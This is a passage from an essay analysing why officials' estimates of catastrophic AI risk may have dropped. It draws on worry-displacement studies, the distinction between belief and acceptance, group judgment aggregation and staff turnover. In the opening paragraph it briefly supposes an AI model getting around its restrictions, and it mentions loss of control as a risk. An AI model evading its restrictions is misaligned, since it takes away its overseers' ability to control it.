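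Another sign that priorities have influenced an estimate would be an official demanding more evidence for bad news than for good news. For example, an official might treat one disappointing model as proof that AGI is far off, but dismiss a model that gets around its restrictions as an isolated case. Optimism that outlasted the reasons for it would also be suspicious. We can't yet test Sacks's optimism this way, because the close competition that reassured him has continued.

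### Is there a limit to how much people worry?

An official might also become less afraid of AI because of a new fear about something else. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Weber (2006) credits earlier evidence to Linville and Fischer and describes a test in which Argentine farmers faced the same decisions about crops in two scenarios. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate and prices. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather that season. The farmers' worry about the climate rose, as expected, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing in politics had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and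 −0.47.

If officials are like these farmers, alarm about China could have lowered their fear of AI without giving them any reason to think AI was safer.

Later tests with larger groups have been less favorable to the hypothesis. For *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, followed people in the United States, Italy and China through the COVID-19 pandemic. As people worried more about the virus, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

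Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues found much the same in Britain in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021). They surveyed 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change about as serious as before, and on the fourth their rating fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Over roughly the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

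*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) surveyed 2,014 people in Ukraine in 2023 and found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. People who said the war had completely changed their lives had 2.35 times the odds of being very worried about climate-related weather, compared with those whose lives it had changed least. But each person answered only once, and anxious people may give high ratings to every question.

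Fears about AI don't seem to displace each other much either. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants who read headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently become less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. If concern about China displaced concern about catastrophe, that would be the reverse case, with a nearer worry displacing a more distant one.

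If officials react as the public did during the pandemic, the race with China probably drew their attention away from catastrophe without changing their estimate of the risk much, as the lowered-priority account predicts. Lost attention can still make an estimate less accurate. An official who put the risk at 2% in January 2025 and then stopped reading about it might still say 2% today, after almost two years of rapid progress in AI.

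Weber also describes a "single action bias," in which people who have taken one step against a danger feel less need to take another. Farmers who could store grain, for example, were less likely to irrigate their fields or sign up for crop insurance, though some may have been right to think they needed these protections less. An official who has just signed an order on hacking might likewise worry less about AI in general, even though the order does nothing about viruses or loss of control.

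### Acting as if a catastrophe will not happen

Officials may also plan as if there will be no catastrophe, even if they don't believe this. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* defines accepting a claim as taking it "as a premise in practical deliberation and action."

*An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (Cohen, 1992) distinguishes belief, which is involuntary and comes in degrees, from acceptance, which is a policy that a person chooses and either adopts or doesn't. A juror may feel fairly sure that a defendant is guilty but accept that he is innocent for the purpose of the verdict because the prosecution hasn't proved its case.

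Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that it can be reasonable to accept a claim in one situation and not in another. The neighbor with the leaking roof might assume that the river won't flood when drawing up a budget, but still move the car uphill after heavy rain. Budgeting requires some fixed assumptions, while moving the car takes little effort. Bratman distinguishes this kind of acceptance from pretending that a claim is true.

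In the simple model, an official who accepts "there will be no catastrophe" when planning data centers sets p to zero for that decision, whatever they believe. The decision is therefore not evidence of their estimate. The same official might use 2% when deciding whether to pay for tests of bioweapon risks. Such differences could explain why officials warned about frontier models in the AI Action Plan but let developers decide whether to release their models' weights.

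Cohen's distinction also applies to what officials say. A football coach who tells the team "we're going to win on Saturday" isn't lying, but his statement isn't a good reason to bet on the team. When Vance ruled out an AI takeover in September 2026, he may have been telling reporters what he believed, or stating the assumption on which the administration intended to govern.

Soter uses the distinction to suggest that when people seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something despite the evidence, these may really be reasons to accept it. For example, if Sacks was right that pessimism could lose America the AI race, that would be a reason to plan for success.

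One way to tell belief from acceptance is to see whether someone wants cheap precautions. Someone who is sure that nothing will go wrong has no use for an emergency plan, but someone who only assumes so to set a budget should still want one. The emergency planning in the AI Action Plan is only weak evidence of acceptance rather than belief, because it is also useful for ordinary breakdowns.

### How three officials can choose a policy that none of them wants

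A government's policy may not match the beliefs of anyone in it. In an invented example, three officials are considering safeguards against hacking, engineered viruses and loss of control. Each safeguard costs $10 billion and removes 10% of one danger, and the officials value the loss from any catastrophe at $50 trillion. A safeguard is therefore worth buying if the probability of its danger is above 0.2%.

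| | Hacking catastrophe | Engineered virus | Loss of control | Safeguards worth having |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury official | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | Hacking only |
| Health official | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | Virus only |
| Science adviser | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | Loss of control only |
| Average of the three | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | All three |

If they vote on each safeguard separately, each one loses by two votes to one and the government adopts nothing, even though every official wanted one safeguard and thinks the total chance of catastrophe is about 1.2%. Their average estimates would have justified all three safeguards, but an outsider might wrongly conclude that the government put each danger at 0.2% or lower.

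Suppose the Treasury and health officials make a deal to vote for each other's safeguards. Each gains $40 billion from the safeguard they wanted and loses $5 billion on the other, so both are better off. The government then protects the country from hackers and viruses but not from loss of control. This looks like the narrowed-risk account, but the science adviser could have made the same kind of deal with either colleague, and the government would then have protected against loss of control.

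The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine a related problem in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose two of three officials think the danger from AI is serious, and two think testing would reduce it, but only one thinks both. A majority accepts each reason for testing, but a majority votes against it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's judgments can always avoid such contradictions if it meets a few modest conditions, such as giving every member equal weight.

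List and Pettit still think that groups can have beliefs. A group could vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, which would keep its positions consistent. The government would then introduce testing, even though two of its three officials opposed it. The AI Action Plan's warning about frontier models could be the government's view in this sense even if some of its signers had never thought about it.

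In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis to describe government policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different interests, information and power. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, at first thought that Soviet missiles in Cuba made little difference to the military balance, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to attack. The government chose a blockade. We can't infer from that choice how dangerous "Washington" thought the missiles were, because the officials who argued over it disagreed about the danger.

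On Allison's account, an official's estimate matters to the extent that the official can influence the decision. When Sacks called Trump one morning in May 2026, Sacks's view counted for more than the estimates of people who had worked on the order for weeks.

### Changing minds and changing staff

A government's average estimate can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten officials work on AI policy. After an election, six officials whose average estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 3% leave, and six whose average is 1% replace them. The four who stay lower their estimate from 2% to 1.5%. The overall average falls from 2.6% to 1.2%. It would have fallen to 1.4% if the four had not changed their minds, so replacement accounts for 1.2 points of the 1.4-point drop and changed minds for only 0.2.

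The senior officials of 2025 were all new, so the change of personnel alone could explain how their views differed from those of Biden's government. Career staff, such as the scientists and analysts who stayed when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, could have been persuaded to change their views, but they had much less influence over the decision to drop safeguards.

If officials had been persuaded, one could check whether the argument that persuaded them was any good. When new officials replace old ones, there may be no such argument. The voters who brought in the new officials may have been thinking about prices or immigration, and those officials may have held the same view of AI for years.

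To measure persuasion, researchers have to question the same people twice, as Evensen and colleagues did. They noted that some earlier surveys had questioned different people in different years, so a change in the average could have come from a change in who answered. Their own survey still lost a third of its original 2,777 participants before the second round. Such losses would be a bigger problem with officials, because those who disagree most with a new policy are often the first to leave, and those still available for a second interview may never have worried much.

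A change of priorities can also lower risk estimates through hiring, without anyone deceiving themselves. A president who wants rapid growth in AI will look for advisers who are enthusiastic about it, and people who think AI might kill millions are less likely to be enthusiastic or to want the job. Even if the president has no opinion about the size of the risk, the staff's average estimate will be lower than before, and most of the advisers who say the danger is small will believe it.
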